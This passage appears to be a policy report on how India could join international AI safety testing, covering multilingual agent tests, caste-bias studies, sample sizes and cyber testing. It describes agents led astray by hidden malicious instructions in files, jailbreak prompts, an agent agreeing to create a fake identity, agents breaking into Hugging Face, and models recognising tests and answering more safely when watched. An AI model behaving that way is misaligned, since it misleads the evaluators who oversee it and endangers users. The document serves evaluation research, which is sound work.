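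The third test added Hindi and moved from chatbots to agents. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two models simulated tools, such as email and banking, and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal. In others, an innocent request led the agent to a file containing a hidden malicious instruction. Others were too vague to carry out safely, such as a request to send private information to someone when two people in the address book had that name.

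The larger model passed about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. An agent could fail without causing harm, either by refusing a harmless task or by being unable to operate the tools in some of the vaguer ones. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks, and the pattern in Hindi was similar. The pass rate therefore combines dangerous behaviour with incompetence, and a bank considering an AI assistant would want a separate measure of each.

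Seah and colleagues found no consistent difference in safety between languages, and warned that 156 tasks were too few for firm conclusions. At a pass rate of 46%, the margin of error on 156 tasks is about eight percentage points either way, before counting errors in translation or grading. The automated judges disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Automated grading is the obvious way for India to save money, but it was least reliable in languages India would most want to test.

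Neither report names an Indian body among the participants. The network relied on a native Telugu speaker in Canada, although India has more than 80 million native speakers of the language.

### Caste, names and missing records

Testers who only translated foreign prompts would miss some faults. For example, a model can discriminate by caste in English, and a benchmark written in London or San Francisco is unlikely to test for this. In the 2025 DECASTE study, Vijayaraghavan and colleagues compared how leading language models portray Dalits and Shudras, two groups that have long faced discrimination, with how they portray dominant castes. They found that the models reproduced stereotypes about social life, work, education and politics.

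MIT Technology Review published a smaller test in October 2025. It gave GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, 105 sentences with a blank to fill with either "Dalit" or "Brahmin", such as one about a clever man and one about a sewage cleaner. GPT-5 chose the stereotyped answer in 80 of them, or 76%. Choosing at random would have produced about 52. The test covered one model and used very artificial sentences, so it cannot show how often a real applicant loses a loan or a job because of caste. But it shows that a widely used product had learned the stereotypes, and that a reporter and a student could measure them with free software from Britain's AI Security Institute.

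*ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), a project based at Ashoka University near Delhi, is building an Indian database of AI safety risks, starting with education and lending. It counts something as a safety risk if a new version of the AI system could reduce it, which includes caste bias in a lending model but not job losses across the economy. It also describes a problem that a foreign tester could easily miss. Many Indians use initials in place of a surname to hide their caste, and a lending app that requires the full name would remove this protection, even if it never asked about caste.

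The database lists possible harms without estimating how likely they are. Aggarwal and colleagues say that India has too few records of actual AI harm to make such estimates, and they doubt that past frequencies are a good guide to AI failures. Testers could use the list to decide what to look for, but they would still have to run the tests and count the failures.

### How large a test would India need?

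Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of risky prompts in English, and a tester wants to find out whether the rate rises to 5% in Tamil. The number of prompts needed in each language is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two rates are p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.05. Each p(1 − p) term measures how much a yes-or-no result varies by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the rates, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of prompts the test needs.

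The number 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², and it reflects how much error the tester will accept. The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, which means a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With these values,

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0475) / 0.0009 ≈ 585

Testing English and the Constitution's 22 languages for one category of risk, such as fraud, would take 585 prompts per language, or about 13,500 in total. Covering five categories, as the network did in its second test, would take about 67,000. Three of the network's categories had only 100 prompts per language, which is enough to reliably detect a rise from 2% only if the true rate in the other language is about 12% or higher.

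Most of the recurring cost is in reading the answers. If two people each spend two minutes on every answer, together they need about 900 hours. At an assumed ₹500 an hour, that comes to roughly ₹450,000 for one model and one risk category. Translating and adapting the prompts could easily cost more than this the first time, but testers could reuse them on other models. Finding the 46 reviewers, two for each language, would be harder, especially for smaller languages such as Bodo.

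Replacing the reviewers with an automated judge may save less than it seems. Suppose the judge misses half of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. The true rates of 2% and 5% would then appear as about 3% and 4.4%. This roughly halves the gap, so the tester would need nearly 2,700 prompts per language instead of 585. A sensible compromise is to have the judge grade everything, have people check a random sample in each language, and use their corrections to adjust the totals.

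Comparing 22 languages with English at a 5% risk of error in each comparison would make about one language look more dangerous by chance, even if all were equally safe. Keeping the overall risk near 5% would require a stricter standard and about 1,130 prompts per language, or 26,000 in all. Starting with 585 per language and retesting only the languages that looked worse, with new prompts, would take fewer prompts.

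### Five possible roles

| Role | What India has | What it lacks | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing in Indian languages and social settings | Native speakers, university researchers and spare chips | A permanent team and widely used benchmarks | Nobody, for open models; the network's members, for a joint test |
| Testing cyber risks to public digital systems | Very large payment and identity systems, and CERT-In's access to Mythos | A known test site where agents could safely attack copies of these systems | The systems' operators, and Anthropic if the testers use Mythos |
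| Training evaluators from other developing countries | Universities and ties with many governments | Its own experience of testing frontier models | Partner governments and whoever pays |
| Sharing incident data | A very large number of users, and compulsory reporting of cyber incidents | A working national database of AI incidents | Indian regulators, companies and foreign partners |
| Mutual recognition of test results | Experience with security certificates for IT products | Agreed AI standards and accredited laboratories | Every government that would accept the results |

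India could begin the language work on its own. Singapore has published the prompts from the second joint test, so an Indian university could repeat the Telugu part with five graders instead of one. It could also rewrite the prompts, because the Telugu version still contained questions about pupils at Japanese high schools, carried over from the original Japanese dataset. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting names, places and cultural references to each language.

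Kenya has shown how a member without a large laboratory can contribute. For the third test, it wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools for them. India could do the same for fraud over its payment apps. The results would also be useful abroad, because tens of millions of people in neighbouring countries speak Bengali, Urdu, Nepali or Tamil, which are among the 22 languages.

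Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab would have India evaluate more than language. Aneja (2026) argues in *An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty* that India's opportunity is to show how AI can be useful to real people, and that it needs to measure the technology's effects properly. For example, researchers might compare the harvests of 500 farmers who use an advice app with those of 500 who do not. This would take a season, and a developer may replace its model every few months, so such a test is better suited to deciding whether to fund an app than whether a new model is safe to release.

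The cyber role is more ambitious. UPI, India's instant payment system, handles more than 20 billion transactions a month, and Aadhaar, the national identity system, covers nearly everyone. India could build isolated copies of such systems, fill them with invented people and accounts, and test whether an AI agent can break in. Other countries would have a direct interest in the results. The Philippines and Ethiopia, for example, have based their identity systems on MOSIP, open-source software developed in Bengaluru, so a flaw in the shared code could affect several countries at once.

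Publishing such a result too early would help criminals, so the testers would have to tell the operators first and release a summary only after every country that uses the software had had time to repair it. The operators might reasonably hesitate to give a foreign company's model access to even a copy of the software. India would also need to contain the agents much better than the laboratory whose agents broke into Hugging Face. If it did, it would have something to offer Britain, which led the cyber part of the network's third test.

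India is in a weaker position to train others, though it has begun to take on a teaching role in AI generally. IANS's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026) reported in October that India was one of ten pilot countries in a programme with the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, through which developing countries learn from each other. Participants at a workshop in New Delhi discussed test environments for checking that AI tools are fair, robust and safe before governments use them widely. But India's institute cannot teach frontier testing while it is still recruiting, and Kenya currently has more experience than India of the network's joint tests.

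India will also have competition. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference in China, calls for cooperation to give more countries usable evaluation tools and methods. Its contributors include people from Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, and Sri Lanka's computer emergency team. India could still offer hands-on experience by inviting officials from Nepal or Tanzania to grade answers in a real test alongside Indian staff, though it would have to run a test first.

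Incident data is clearly needed. Qiao and colleagues assessed how well prepared 24 countries were to govern frontier AI and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. India's size could make its records especially valuable. A fault that affects one user in a million would probably go unnoticed in Singapore but could affect a hundred or more people in India.

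Health may be a good place for India to start. In September 2025, a research institute under the Indian Council of Medical Research, together with IndiaAI, joined a network of health regulators that shares good practice and information on AI, according to HealthAI (2025), the body that runs it. If an X-ray tool began to miss tuberculosis in patients with diabetes, India could warn a regulator in another country that had bought the same tool. But hospitals would first need somewhere to report the missed cases. Companies and foreign governments would also want to know who could see their reports.

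Mutual recognition should probably come last. Under it, Japan, for example, would accept an Indian laboratory's test results for a model instead of repeating the tests. India has experience with this kind of arrangement. Since 2013 it has issued security certificates for IT products under the Common Criteria, an international agreement whose other members accept them up to a certain level. Those certificates rest on detailed common standards, but in the network's own AI tests, human graders sometimes disagreed about whether the same behaviour was harmful. The savings would also be small at first, since few governments require these tests. In the meantime, India and another country could test the same model separately and publish how far their results differ.

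### Would India be leaving severe risks to others?

A possible objection is that India would spend its effort testing how AI models handle accents and stereotypes while Britain and the United States studied cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. India would then depend on foreign judgements about dangers that its own banks and power grids still face.

Language tests are more useful than the objection implies, because safeguards that hold in English can fail in other languages, as the Brown University study of GPT-4 showed. In the network's second test, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. The institute would not need a team of biologists to check whether a model refuses requests in Marathi for help with a biological weapon. It could record whether the model refused and pass any worrying answer to the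 developer, without judging whether the instructions would work.

But language tests measure only a model's safeguards, and an attacker using a stolen or modified model may face none. An AI agent looking for flaws in a power company's software mostly reads code, so the user's language hardly matters. The objection would therefore be right if India ran only language tests.

India doesn't have to cover every severe risk itself to avoid this. The network already divides the work. In the third test, Singapore led on fraud and data leaks, and Britain led on cybersecurity. India could sensibly join on the strength of its languages, learn from the British work, and then build its own expertise in cyber testing, where it has the most to protect. It could leave biological testing to others for longer. Even then, it would need some full-time specialists of the kind Ravindran and Joshi want, because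 someone in Delhi has to be able to tell whether a foreign test result is convincing.

### When the model knows it is a test

All these plans depend on a model behaving the same way in a test as in ordinary use, which is becoming less safe to assume. In the network's third test, agents sometimes noticed that their surroundings were simulated. Seah and colleagues counted at least two cases in English for the larger model and five for the smaller one. One agent agreed to create a fake identity and use it to apply for an American Social Security number, but added that people should use such simulations responsibly.

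In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish test transcripts from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Newer models' outputs more often mention that they might be in a test.

Testing with more prompts doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a model's true rate of harmful answers is 5% in both English and Tamil, but it recognises 60% of the English prompts as a test and answers all of those safely. Its measured rate in English falls to 2%, while its rate in Tamil stays at 5%. With 585 prompts per language and sound statistics, the tester would report the same gap as in the earlier example, although the model is equally dangerous in both languages. If the model recognised the Tamil prompts instead, perhaps because of clumsy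 translation, it would look safer in Tamil than it is.

Realistic material makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. A Telugu question about a pupil in Yokohama is obviously odd, but a message from a shopkeeper in Guntur about a failed UPI payment could easily be real. Indian testers could write thousands of such messages, keep them off the internet and replace them regularly. If the developer allows it, testers can also check the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, though a model may recognise one without mentioning it.

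Even a very good test can show only that a model behaved well under the test conditions. India would still need reports of what models do in real hospitals, banks and government offices, so it has good reason to build the incident database alongside the language tests.
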